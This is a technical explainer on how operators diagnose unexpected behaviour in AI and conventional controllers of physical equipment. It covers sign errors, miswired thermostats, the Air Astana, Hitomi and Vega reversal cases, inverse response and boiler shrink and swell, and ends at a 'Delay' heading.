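# Bugs and unexpected behaviour in AI systems that control physical equipment, and how operators diagnose them

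## How an AI system controls physical equipment, and where it can go wrong

An AI system controls physical equipment when its output moves something, such as a valve, fan, motor or brake. Such systems set the cooling of buildings and data centres, drive taxis and mining trucks, and run small growing chambers for plants. Sometimes the equipment does the opposite of what its operator expected. For example, a call for heat cools the room, or a car that has stopped correctly pulls away. To know what to fix, someone then has to find out whether the problem lies in a cable, a line of code, a trained model, the goal the designers specified or, occasionally, only the operator's expectation.

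### Once round the loop

Every system that controls physical equipment, with or without AI, works in a control loop, a repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference case an air-handling unit at the British Columbia Institute of Technology that serves six classrooms and an office area. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning.) Suppose an AI system runs this unit on a cold morning.

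Sensor readings, such as a classroom temperature of 18 °C, can be late, slightly wrong or missing. Software therefore first turns them into a state estimate, which combines measurements and guesses to give the best current figures for the room, the weather and the equipment. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system in which this step cuts off physically impossible temperatures and fills in missing readings from the same unit's recent pattern at that time of day.

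The estimate goes to the policy, the written or learned rule that turns measurements into commands, such as opening the heating valve to 60%. The actuator carries out the command. Here it is an electronic valve that lets hot water from the boiler into a coil in the air stream. Air warms as it passes the coil and flows on to the classroom. Control engineers call the physical thing being controlled the plant, which here is the room with its coil and ducts. The room warms a little, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle starts again. A cycle lasts five minutes in the hotel system and a fraction of a second in a car.

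The simplest model of the room that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give is one line long (with the separate sources of heat added together):

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_o - T}{R} + Q$$

$T$ is the room temperature, $T_o$ is the outdoor temperature, $C$ is the heat the room stores per degree, $R$ is the resistance of the walls to heat flow, and $Q$ is the heat arriving from the heating system, the sun and the people inside. The command affects the room temperature only by changing the heating system's part of $Q$. So a classroom can keep getting colder with the heating valve open and every part working, if the walls lose more heat than the coil and the pupils supply.

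The policy usually aims for a target value, called a setpoint. In one configuration in the same review, the heating setpoint is 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 60 °F (about 16 °C) otherwise. Many buildings also leave a band between the heating and cooling setpoints in which neither runs. If a cleaner comes in at 10:30 p.m. and finds the room at 17 °C with the heating valve shut, the system is working correctly, because the room is still above the night setpoint.

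Designers build or train the controller to optimise a quantity called the objective, which includes weights, priorities and constraints. The setpoint is only one part of it. A typical objective for a building is to use as little energy as possible while keeping the temperature within limits.

### Supervisory and direct control

An AI system can act on this loop at two levels. In direct control, it sends commands straight to the actuators. In supervisory control, it chooses setpoints for simpler controllers, which move the valves and fans. These are very often PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which use a formula to compute each command from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues stress that the physical loop is the same in both cases and that only the point where the AI connects to it differs.

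Chiller plants, which make cold water for large buildings, are an example of the supervisory arrangement. Google and the equipment maker Trane tested an AI agent on two of them. The agent issued twelve numbers at a time, mostly setpoints, plus commands to switch machines on or off. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that the building management system (the computer that runs a building's equipment) then checked each command for safety and could change it before passing it on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the agent handed control back to the building's ordinary rules when it had no safe action available. An investigator who reads only the AI's log can therefore blame the AI for a command that the equipment never received.

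Direct control has fewer layers to check, but also fewer that can stop a bad command. Designers usually add fixed limits. In the hotel system, a command can move a valve by at most ten percentage points per five-minute cycle, so a shut valve would need at least fifty minutes to open fully. An operator who expects it to open at once may think it has jammed.

### What the AI part may be

The AI part can be a learned policy, a neural network that takes in measurements and outputs commands. Designers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which each action receives a numerical reward and training favours actions with high rewards. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on past records from a commercial data centre in China and let it set the fan speed and valve opening of the cooling units in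 two server rooms. For a room with eleven units, each command contains 22 numbers. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*, by the vendor Phaidra, describes a supervisory version in which a learned agent already sends setpoints to the pumping units that distribute coolant in working data centres. *AI cooling optimization* (Uptime Institute, 2026) confirms that operators increasingly use AI for data-centre cooling, and warns that the savings they report are not always comparable.

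Other designs split the work between a learned predictor and an optimiser. The predictor estimates the result of each possible command, and an ordinary search program picks the command with the best predicted result. In each cycle, the agent built by Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 permitted commands, discarded those it predicted would break a temperature or flow limit, and ranked the rest by predicted energy use. BrainBox AI, a current commercial product that Trane bought in 2025, appears to work similarly. According to BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste*, its software starts cooling earlier when a very hot day is forecast and turns the chillers down when a crowd leaves. Trane says its network includes more than 68,000 buildings.

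A language model, a program trained on text, can also control equipment if its developer gives it tools, which are functions such as "read the soil moisture" or "run the pump" that it calls by writing out a request. In the best-known case, Martin DeVido, a developer in Idaho, connected Anthropic's model Claude to a single tomato plant. According to dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, the model reads temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture about every 30 minutes and chooses whether to run the grow light, heat mat, fan or water pump. DeVido, posting as @d33v33d0, explains in *CLAUDE + SOL* that each cycle ends with a "sleep" tool, which the model uses to set the length of the pause and write a summary. Only the summary carries over to the next cycle. Anthropic's event page, *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), gives the length of the run as 100 days. By May 2026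 DeVido was working on a larger farming system, as Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* reports. The use of language models in buildings is less advanced, and Ali and colleagues cite a review of 66 studies that rates them as still at the research stage for running heating and cooling on their own.

Self-driving vehicles use a driving stack, a chain of programs, several of them learned. Perception turns camera, radar and laser signals into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. An automated driving system (ADS) is all the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Volvo runs an ADS commercially in driverless trucks at European customer sites, and *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes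 what it takes to diagnose one. Robotaxis are far more numerous. Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026 and operates in 15 markets, according to *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to regulator data reproduced in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

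### Five sources of unexpected behaviour

Behaviour is unexpected when the outcome differs from what the operator expected. This definition deliberately covers both wrong outcomes and wrong expectations, because an operator who has misunderstood a heater sees the same difference as one whose heater has failed. An operator can look for the cause in five places.

- Reversed or broken hardware: a part moves the wrong way, or fails to move, whatever the command. A plumber swaps the pipes of a shower, and the hot tap runs cold.
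- Healthy physics that the operator misread: the equipment works, but the operator expected it to move differently. A car heater blows cold air until the engine has warmed up.
- A software bug: code, data or configuration departs from what its designers specified. A heating timer misses the change to summer time and starts an hour late.
- A learned-model error: a trained model makes a false prediction, although the code and the objective are both as intended. A phone keyboard "corrects" a friend's rare surname to a common word.
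- A misspecified objective: the system carries out the objective as written, but the objective does not express what its designers wanted. A navigation program set to find the shortest route sends a car down a farm track.

A sign error is a reversal that makes an input act in the opposite direction to the one assumed. It can occur in a cable, a settings file or a trained model. An inverse response is normal physical behaviour in which the plant first moves in the opposite direction to its final movement, as when a cyclist steers briefly left to begin a turn to the right.

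These five kinds of fault can look identical from outside. Ali and colleagues encountered two of them while developing a controller for a hotel's chilled-water valves. They had built a simulator from the building's records, in which hot rooms and open valves went together because the old controller opened the valve whenever a room got hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced this link but missed the valve's cooling effect, so a policy that relied on it could shut the valve in order to cool the room. That would be a learned-model error. They also saw that a reward for using less energy than usual would favour keeping the valve permanently shut while comfort collapsed, so they set that reward to zero. Keeping it would have given them a misspecified objective. In both cases a guest would notice a hot room with the cooling off, which a jammed valve would also cause. These faults need different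 fixes, since retraining won't free a jammed valve and better data won't correct a bad reward. The hardest distinction is often between a bug and a misspecified objective, which depends on whether the system departed from its specification or followed it.

### Why physical systems are harder to debug than ordinary software

A programmer can usually run a faulty program again with the same input, stop it halfway and inspect it. This is rarely possible with physical equipment, first because equipment responds slowly. Engineers describe a slow system by its time constant, the time it needs to cover 63.2% of its total response to a sudden change. In the room equation above, the time constant is $R$ times $C$. In an invented room with a time constant of three hours, a heater that will eventually raise the temperature by 4 °C raises it by only 0.11 °C after one five-minute cycle and about 1.1 °C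 after an hour.

That is also the forecasting model's average error, one cycle ahead, for the small room cooling units in the hotel that Ali and colleagues studied; for the large air-handling units, the error was 0.37 °C. One cycle therefore gives little evidence of whether a command worked, or even whether it worked in the right direction. Diagnosis often relies on the residual, the difference between what a model of the healthy system predicts and what the sensors measure. Noise keeps the residual from being zero even in a building with no faults, so somebody has to judge how large it must grow before it counts as a fault.

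Some sensor errors do not average out. Luo and colleagues compared the water temperature at a chiller's outlet with the temperature in the common pipe that it feeds. When only one chiller is running, the two readings should agree, though even perfect sensors might differ slightly because they sit in different places. The readings drifted apart, then jumped when the chiller sensors were recalibrated, which could have happened without any change in the water. During the same trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed the agent's commands to the equipment. Comparing results from before and after any one of these changes therefore mixes in the effects of others.

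Investigators also can't repeat the run. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and only one real plant per site, which yielded about 300 measurements a day, each under a combination of weather and demand that would not recur. Most of the data available to investigators is closed-loop, meaning it was recorded while a controller was already reacting to the plant. Such records can mislead, as they did with the hotel's hot rooms and open valves. Volvo's investigators typically get a single recording of several gigabytes per incident, with a short report written after the truck stopped. Seegers and colleagues found that the time in the report can be several minutes late, while automated log analysis needs the time of the fault to within a few seconds. A fault that shows up in the driving software can also start elsewhere, in a sensor, a timing delay between modules or a wrong configuration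 value.

Meanwhile the fault can do harm. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after two incidents. The Bulgarian news article *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (Sega, 2026) reports that three of the cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day one tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to the department, similar incidents had happened as early as 18 May. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

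Operators who want to avoid such episodes give an AI system control gradually. The data centre in China first let Zhan and colleagues control four of the eleven cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. Ali and colleagues are more cautious. They run their policy "in shadow" on 104 units, where the software logs its commands but never executes them. This protects the guests, but it can't expose faults such as a valve that turns the wrong way, because the commands never reach the equipment.

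## Reversed wiring, signs and settings

A controller whose valve turns the wrong way does more harm than no controller, because each correction adds to the error it should remove. How fast the error grows depends on how strongly the controller reacts and how well the plant steadies itself.

### What a sign error does to a loop

Control loops rely on negative feedback, which means that the controller pushes against the error: it heats when the room is too cold and cools when the room is too warm. Take a room with a heat pump, which can do both, and let the command be proportional to the gap between the setpoint and the temperature. Without the sun and the people, the earlier room equation becomes

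$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -a\,(T - T_{out}) + bK\,(T_{set} - T)$$

The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls, and $a$ equals $1/RC$ in the earlier notation. In the second term, $K$ is the gain (how strongly the controller reacts to each degree of error) and $b$ is how much one unit of command changes the rate at which the room warms. In this example, $a$ is 0.1 per hour, $bK$ is 0.5 per hour, the setpoint is 20 °C and the outside temperature is 10 °C.

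When everything is connected properly, both terms stabilise the room's temperature. Any departure from the final temperature shrinks at a rate of $a + bK$, or 0.6 per hour, so it halves about every 70 minutes. The room settles at 18.3 °C, slightly below the setpoint, because this kind of controller heats only while the temperature is below it.

Swapping two wires changes the sign of $b$. The rate becomes $bK - a$, and departures from the balance point, 22.5 °C in this example, grow at 0.4 per hour, doubling about every 1.7 hours. A room that starts at 18 °C, 4.5 °C below the balance point, falls to 13.5 °C, 9 °C below it, in about 1.7 hours. If a sunny afternoon had first warmed the room to 24 °C, the same fault would have driven the temperature up.

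No real heat pump could follow this curve for long. After another 1.7 hours, the equation gives a room temperature of 4.5 °C and a cooling rate of nearly 8 °C per hour, but the heat pump would reach full output well before then. The room then settles at the temperature where heat leaking in through the walls balances full cooling. Someone who opens the log only at that stage sees a steady temperature and a machine at full output, with no sign of a runaway.

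If the leak through the walls is stronger than the reversed push ($a > bK$), a reversed loop settles at the wrong temperature instead of running away. With $bK$ at 0.05 per hour, the correct loop settles at 13.3 °C and the reversed one at 0 °C, but the reversed room takes days to get close to that. If both start at 18 °C, after five hours the correct loop has reached 15.5 °C and the reversed loop 14.0 °C, while a room with the heat pump switched off would be at 14.9 °C. An operator who finds 14 °C on a cold day will probably suspect a draughty window or an undersized heat pump before a crossed wire.

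Many controllers also correct for the accumulated error through integral action, the I in PID. In a healthy loop it closes the gap between 18.3 °C and 20 °C. In a reversed loop it removes the protection that the leaky walls gave. If the correction builds up at a rate $K_i$ for each degree of error, departures grow or shrink at the rates $s$ that solve

$$s^2 + (a + bK)\,s + bK_i = 0$$

Reversing $b$ makes the last term negative. The two solutions for $s$ then have a negative product, so one of them is positive and the error grows, however small $K_i$ is. Any reversal therefore becomes a runaway, although a slow one may take a couple of days to show. For example, if integral action with $bK_i$ at 0.01 per hour squared is added to the weak reversed loop above, the error doubles about every nine hours until the actuator reaches its limit.

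Two reversals in one loop cancel, since only the product of the signs matters. A building can therefore run for years with a backwards valve and a minus sign that somebody once added to the software to make up for it. Whoever later repairs one of the two, quite correctly, creates a runaway. (A stray minus sign can also get into the reward that trains a policy, in which case training favours the outcomes that the designers wanted to prevent.)

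### A heat pump that heats when it should cool

One wrong thermostat setting causes the most common reversal of this kind. A heat pump moves heat into or out of a house, depending on the position of a reversing valve. A single wire from the thermostat's O/B terminal switches that valve. A live wire selects cooling on an O-type heat pump and heating on a B-type, so the installer has to enter the type in the thermostat's settings. If the entry is wrong, a thermostat set to cool heats the house instead. As the house gets warmer, the call for cooling stays on and the heating continues. A simple thermostat can only switch the equipment on or off, so the heat pump runs at full output from the start of the fault.

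Google's *Troubleshoot heat pump issues* gives owners of Nest thermostats a short test. The owner sets the thermostat to heat, raises the target until the display turns orange, waits a few minutes and feels the air from the vents, then does the same for cooling. If heat mode blows cool air, the owner switches the thermostat's setting from O to B, or from B to O, and tests both modes again. Feeling the air works well because its temperature changes within minutes, while the room's may take hours. If the new setting doesn't help, the owner should turn off the power and check the O/B wire for corrosion and a loose fit.

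The mistake survives installation because of the default setting. Google's older Nest models start at O, and so does a competing thermostat from Copeland, whose instructions also call for changing it if the system cools in heat mode. An installer who leaves the default unchanged therefore gets a system that works correctly with O-type heat pumps but swaps heating and cooling with B-type ones. No equipment is broken in the reversed system and the thermostat's code is correct, but the fault is still a software bug because the configuration departs from what the heat pump's designers specified.

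Another setting, which controls whether the valve switches once a season or in every cycle, can cause a milder version of the symptom. Google describes it in a separate configuration guide. With the wrong choice, some heat pumps blow a short burst of cold air at the end of each heating cycle. An owner who changed O to B because of that burst would swap heating and cooling entirely, so it helps to check the air from the vent for several minutes before changing anything.

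An AI system that chose the setpoints for a reversed thermostat would have the same problem as the owner. Its log would show that the house was hot and that the system had correctly requested cooling, but lowering the setpoint further would prolong the heating.

### Air Astana flight 1388: crossed cables

Official investigations of an aircraft, a satellite and a rocket have traced reversals in far more detail. None of these cases involved AI, but each reversal lay between the controller and the equipment it controlled, so it would have affected an AI controller too.

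On 11 November 2018 an Embraer 190 of the Kazakh airline Air Astana took off from Alverca, near Lisbon, with three pilots and three technicians on board. It was the aircraft's first flight after weeks of heavy maintenance by the Portuguese firm OGMA. SKYbrary's *E190, manoeuvring, northeast of Lisbon Portugal 2018* summarises the final report of GPIAAF, the Portuguese accident investigators. The cloud began at 500 feet, so the pilots soon lost sight of the ground. The captain tried to engage the autopilot but could not. Just over a minute after take-off the crew declared an emergency, and for a while they considered coming down in the sea. FlightGlobal describes a reconstruction from the flight data in which the aircraft rolls left past 90° while the yoke (the control wheel) is hard over to the right.

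Mechanics had connected the aileron cables the wrong way round in both wings. Ailerons are the hinged panels near the wingtips that roll an aircraft. On this type, cables carry the pilot's commands to hydraulic units that move the ailerons. The elevators, the rudder and the spoilers (panels on top of the wings that help with rolling) normally get their commands through a computer, the flight control module. So when the captain turned the yoke to the right, the ailerons rolled the aircraft left, while the spoilers presumably still acted to roll it right.

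The software made this hard to diagnose, partly because it had no failed component to report. Every part responded properly to the signal it received, and the aircraft had no automatic check that compared the yoke with the ailerons. Apart from repeated alerts about abnormal attitudes, the crew received only one message, which concerned the autopilot. The module was also moving three sets of surfaces by its own calculations, so the pilots could not easily tell which movements they had commanded.

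About thirty seconds after declaring the emergency, the crew switched the flight controls to direct mode, which bypasses the module so that the elevators, rudder and spoilers move in proportion to the pilots' inputs. They went back and forth between the modes before settling on direct. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Embraer ERJ-190LR (ERJ-190-100 LR) P4-KCJ, Sunday 11 November 2018*, another summary of the investigation, the situation improved considerably, though rolling remained difficult. Direct mode could not repair the cables, but it probably helped because the pilots no longer had to fight corrections that assumed normal ailerons. The remaining trouble was concentrated in roll, which the ailerons control.

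People in the cabin then watched the ailerons through the windows, and the crew compared their reports with the position of the yoke. A cockpit display confirmed that the ailerons were behaving erratically. From then on the pilots gave as few roll commands as they could, which amounts to lowering $K$ in the room equation. This slows a reversed loop whether or not anyone has found the fault. They landed at Beja on the third attempt, after almost two hours in the air. One person had a minor injury, and the airframe was too badly strained to be worth repairing.

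Anyone watching the ailerons on the ground would have seen the fault. When someone turns the yoke to the right, the right aileron should rise and the left one should drop. OGMA had several chances to see that they did the opposite. People without relevant experience had temporarily reconnected the cables, and experienced colleagues later fitted new ones in the same positions. The aileron test due at that point had to wait because the aircraft had no electrical power. When power returned, the cockpit display showed a message that the flight controls were not fit for dispatch, and clearing it became the main task.

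That task took a dedicated team eleven days, with help from Embraer. Aerossurance's *ERJ-190 Flying Control Rigging Error* quotes the investigators' view that there was probably no fault behind the message, and that it could not be cleared from the module's memory because a built-in test had not finished. The investigators also established that reversed cables alone would not have triggered the message. The team moved the flight controls repeatedly but missed the reversal because they were watching for the message to disappear.

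The regulations also required an independent inspection, in which a second person checks both that a control works and that it moves the right way. Team leaders who were already managing the work signed off most of these checks, and none of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew what the procedure was for. OGMA rejects part of this account and, according to FlightGlobal, argues that the inquiry put a disproportionate share of the responsibility on the maintenance work. The investigators also criticised the manufacturer's cable diagrams as confusing. Under European certification guidance, a design should make it mechanically impossible to assemble a control in reverse.

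The pilots had the last chance to catch the fault before take-off. They moved the controls as their procedures required, and the controls moved smoothly and freely, but the procedures did not ask them to check which way the surfaces moved. They could have checked this from their seats. FlightGlobal explains that a cockpit page shows the aircraft from behind, with each surface moving as the yoke moves. Air Astana has since added direction to the check. Embraer has added a maintenance page that compares the yoke command with the actual position of the ailerons, and no longer has mechanics remove both cables at once.

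### Hitomi: a minus sign in the thruster table

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite, broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, traces the loss to two separate faults, which made the satellite move in very different ways. Only the second was a sign error.

The first fault was in Hitomi's estimate of its own rotation. The satellite measured rotation with gyroscopes, which drift slightly, and used a star tracker (a camera that recognises stars) to estimate the drift and subtract it. After each change of target, the software gave new star readings a heavy weight so that observations could begin sooner. This made the drift estimate rise sharply but briefly, until further readings brought it down. On 26 March the star tracker dropped out before that could happen, and the estimate stuck at 21.7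 degrees per hour. The software subtracted this false drift and calculated that the satellite was turning when it was not. It then used the reaction wheels, heavy flywheels inside the satellite, to counter the supposed rotation, which made the satellite start turning.

The star tracker came back a few minutes later with correct readings, but the software rejected them. The designers had set it to ignore any star reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, and at 21.7 degrees per hour, the error passes that limit in under three minutes. A sun sensor could have shown that the solar panels were turning away from the sun, but the software did not use it to detect faults. For about six hours the satellite turned steadily, at roughly the speed the software had falsely estimated.

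Meanwhile the wheels were accumulating angular momentum, because the magnetic devices that normally unload them depended on the wrong attitude estimate. At the last radio contact the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, against a limit of 120. Soon afterwards the satellite switched to its emergency mode, which uses thrusters to stop any rotation and find the sun. Over about half an hour, the thrusters spun the satellite until it broke apart. JAXA calculates that the long boom carrying some of the instruments would break at 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis, compared with 0.006 degrees per second during the earlier slow rotation.

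The cause was a table of 24 numbers that converts a request for torque (turning force) into firing times for four thrusters. Operators had uploaded a new table on 28 February because extending the boom had changed how the satellite's mass was distributed. One software tool produced the numbers, and an operator typed them into a second tool. Six were negative but had to be entered as positive values. The operator knew the tools but had never done this job, and left the minus signs in without knowing they had to be removed.

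JAXA gives a simplified example. Suppose the controller requests 100 units of torque in the negative direction about the Z axis. The correct firing times for thrusters 1 to 4 are 0, 100, 0 and 100. With the minus signs left in, they come out as 0, −100, 0 and −100. A thruster can't fire for a negative time, but the next step in the software hides the problem. To save fuel, it subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them, since equal thrust from all four produces no turning:

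$$(0,\,-100,\,0,\,-100) \;\rightarrow\; (100,\,0,\,100,\,0)$$

Thrusters 1 and 3, which produce positive torque, fire in place of 2 and 4. The numbers now look normal, but the satellite turns the wrong way.

Requests for positive torque still worked, so only half of the commands were reversed. That is enough to cause a runaway, because once the satellite is turning in the positive direction, every attempt to slow it speeds it up. Testing the table with only positive requests would have missed the fault, so a test of direction has to cover both directions.

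A simulation before the upload would have revealed the mistake. When JAXA ran one with the faulty table after the loss, the simulated satellite spun faster and faster until it reached the speed at which the solar panels break. The February procedure included a simulator, but nobody ran it with these values. One operator at the support company orally asked another to run a simulation, without saying that the thruster values had changed and needed checking. JAXA did not confirm the result before ordering the upload. The pre-launch operating plan did not mention the job, and the two tools, which experts had built for development tests, had no manual. The faulty table did no visible harm for almost four weeks, until the satellite had to use its thrusters to stop a rotation in an emergency.

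### Vega VV17: swapped actuator cables

The seventeenth flight of Vega, a European rocket, failed on the night of 16 November 2020 with a Spanish Earth-observation satellite and a French research satellite on board. The first three stages worked normally, but when the fourth stage ignited, eight minutes after lift-off, the rocket left its planned path and began to tumble. In less than a day, the launch company, Arianespace, identified the likely cause as two inverted cables in the system that steers the fourth stage, according to SpaceNews.

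That system, called thrust vector control, uses electric actuators to swivel the engine nozzle so that the thrust pushes the stage back on course. ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020) reports an independent commission's finding that technicians had routed and connected the actuators' control lines wrongly, which inverted the steering commands.

It may seem odd that swapping two cables should have this effect, when each signal keeps its own sign. A simple model shows why it can. Let $p$ be the error in one direction, such as up and down, and $q$ the error in the other, left and right. With the cables swapped, the correction for each error acts on the other one:

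$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -kq, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -kp$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\frac{d(p-q)}{dt} = k\,(p-q)$. The difference between the two errors therefore grows at the rate $k$, the same rate at which a correctly wired loop would shrink the errors. Their sum still shrinks, but that does not stop the rocket from tumbling. A real stage has inertia and responds in a more complicated way, but swapping two actuators can still introduce a sign error even though no individual signal is reversed.

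Somebody could have found the reversed cables by commanding one actuator at a time after the last connection and checking which way the nozzle moved. The rocket did go through inspections and tests between the assembly of the fourth stage and final acceptance. ESA says these did not catch the error because the checks that the procedures prescribed were inconsistent with the specific requirements, so a team could complete every check without confirming what the requirements asked for. The assembly instructions were also misleading, and a technician who trusted them had no reason to recheck the connections.

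Arianespace at first blamed "a series of human errors", SpaceWatch.Global reported. The commission's explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat because it begins with the misleading instructions. According to both accounts, the design was sound. The commission recommended extra inspections and tests on the next two rockets, which were already partly built, and permanent changes to how the manufacturer, Avio, assembles and accepts the rockets.

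### How to recognise a sign error

When a controller has a sign error, its corrections make the problem worse, and stronger corrections do so faster. By contrast, a larger command to a stuck valve changes nothing, and an undersized heater still helps a little. The Hitomi satellite turned at a constant 21.7 degrees per hour while its rotation estimate was wrong but its wheels still pushed the right way. Later that morning, the thrusters took over with half their commands reversed, and the spin accelerated until the structure failed.

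A correctly connected loop with too much gain also gets worse when the controller pushes harder, so an investigator can mistake it for a reversed one. The loop with too much gain usually swings back and forth past the target by growing amounts, whereas a simple reversed loop moves away on one side. This difference is harder to see when a person is in the loop. The Air Astana aircraft rocked from side to side because its pilots kept trying new inputs. The shape of that motion alone would not have been enough to identify the reversal, which was confirmed by comparing each command with the movement of the control surface.

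When nobody can see the actuator, operators can test for reversal by reducing the command and watching the response. In the weak reversed loop described earlier, switching the heat pump off would leave the room almost a degree warmer after five hours, and eventually ten degrees warmer. A small deliberate change in the command, known as a step test, can reveal the same fault with less disturbance. If reducing the heating command makes a cold room warmer, operators should check the wiring and settings first.

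## Working equipment that still moves the wrong way

An operator may raise the heating command slightly and find ten minutes later that the room has cooled. Crossed wires could explain this, but so could working equipment that initially moves the temperature the wrong way, a delay before the heat reaches the thermometer, or another controller reacting to the change. If the operator rewires the equipment in any of the last three cases, he will cross wires that were correct.

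### Inverse response

An inverse response usually comes from a command that has two effects, a quick one in the wrong direction and a slower, stronger one in the right direction. As an example, take a plant whose output $y$ follows the command $u$ according to

$$3\,\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} + 4\,\frac{dy}{dt} + y = u - 2\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

Once everything has settled, all rates of change are zero and the output equals the command. But the last term subtracts twice the rate at which the command is changing, so a sudden increase in the command first pushes the output down. Control engineers write the same equation more compactly as a transfer function, the ratio of output to input, in which the letter $s$ stands for "the rate of change of":

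$$G(s) = \frac{1 - 2s}{(1 + s)(1 + 3s)}$$

The two factors in the denominator are lags with time constants of 1 and 3. The numerator is zero at $s = ½$, and this value is called a zero of the plant. *Nonminimum-Phase Zeros* (Hoagg and Bernstein, 2007) quotes a theorem that a stable plant whose output cannot jump starts in the wrong direction after a step exactly when it has an odd number of positive zeros. This plant has one positive zero, so its output starts in the wrong direction.

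The two effects become visible when the fraction is split:

$$G(s) = \frac{2.5}{1 + 3s} - \frac{1.5}{1 + s}$$

The slow effect eventually raises the output by 2.5 and the fast one lowers it by 1.5. If the command steps from 0 to 1, the output is

$$y(t) = 1 + 1.5\,e^{-t} - 2.5\,e^{-t/3}$$

The output falls to about −0.24 near $t = 0.9$, returns to its starting value near $t = 2.35$ and settles at +1. If one unit of time is ten minutes, a controller that takes a reading every five minutes gets four readings in a row below the starting value. An operator who stops the test at any of them will conclude that the plant works backwards. Reversing the controller's sign in response would make a healthy loop with integral action run away.

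A learning algorithm can make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues' agent for chiller plants learned to predict average power use over a fixed period after each command. An algorithm that judged the example plant by its average output in this way would need to look ahead more than 4.1 units of time, not just 2.35, because the average turns positive only after the later rise has made up for the early dip. With a shorter period, the algorithm would learn that the command lowers the output, and more data of the same kind would reinforce that error.

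A real sign error makes such a plant look healthy at first. With crossed wires, the output would rise to 0.24 before falling to −1, so a step test that ended too early would miss the fault. Hoagg and Bernstein plot the response of a similar plant, which starts in the right direction and ends in the wrong one.

Reversing a car is an everyday example of an inverse response. When the driver turns the wheel, the front of the car first swings to one side and later moves to the other. In a simplified model, the front swings out until the car has travelled the distance between its axles, and crosses its original line after twice that distance.

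Better control can't remove the dip. Hoagg and Bernstein show that if a stable system has a positive zero $z$, its step response must satisfy

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-zt}\,y(t)\,dt = 0$$

When later times are given less weight, the area below the output's starting value and the area above it cancel. Feedback doesn't move the plant's zeros, so this also holds under any controller that keeps the plant stable. A controller that makes the output rise sooner also makes it dip deeper. In the example, a proportional controller with a gain above 2 makes the output oscillate with growing amplitude.

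This also limits controllers that learn the inverse of a plant, which gives the command needed to produce a desired movement. The exact inverse of $G$ has $1 - 2s$ in its denominator, so its commands can grow like $e^{t/2}$, doubling every 1.4 units of time. *An Inversion-Based Learning Approach for Improving Impromptu Trajectory Tracking of Robots* (2017) chooses the inputs of the learned part to keep it stable.

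Some positive zeros don't matter in practice. Toronto Metropolitan University's *The effect of a non minimum phase zero* gives a textbook example with a zero at +50, where the dip is almost invisible.

To check for an inverse response, the operator waits out the plant's known response time. Before the test, the operator should write down how long the plant normally takes to settle and how far it dips, using a record of an earlier step in the same plant. In the example, the output takes almost ten units of time to cover 90% of its final change and never drops by more than about a quarter of that change, so a deeper fall would be a reason to stop early.

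### Shrink and swell in a boiler drum

The best-known industrial case is the steam drum of a boiler, which holds boiling water full of bubbles. A controller keeps the water level steady by adjusting the flow of feedwater. King's *Practical Process Control Part 11* explains that the feedwater is usually somewhat cooler than the water in the drum. When more feedwater flows in, less water turns to steam, the bubbles take up less room and the level falls, although the drum now contains more water. A controller that measures only the level then adds more water. If its gain is high, the loop will almost certainly become unstable.

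A related problem occurs when the plant draws more steam. The pressure drops and the bubbles expand, so the level rises while the drum is losing water. As Houtz points out, the level controller then cuts the feedwater when the boiler needs more of it. Engineers call the two movements shrink and swell.

Åström and Bell (2000), in *Drum-boiler dynamics*, compared a physical model of these effects with records from a 160-megawatt power plant unit in Malmö, Sweden. For the experiments, engineers had removed the normal controllers and varied the flows of fuel, feedwater and steam. The model, which needs only nine parameters, very closely reproduced the swelling after changes in the steam valve. It was less accurate after changes in feedwater flow, when it exaggerated the rapid changes in level.

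Both the model and the measurements showed more shrink and swell at medium load than at high load. An operator who is used to the boiler at high load may therefore mistake its normal behaviour at medium load for a fault. Similarly, a measured response time is reliable only near the load at which it was measured. Åström and Bell cite a 1995 paper that attributes about 30% of emergency shutdowns in French pressurised-water reactors to poor control of the water level in their steam generators.

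The usual remedy, called three-element control, measures the steam leaving the boiler and sets the feedwater flow to match it. The level controller then makes only small corrections. King notes that the bubbles still shrink and swell, but the feedwater now changes in the correct direction from the start. An operator can also compare the two flows by hand. If more water is entering than steam is leaving, the drum is gaining water, even if its level is falling.

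### Delay

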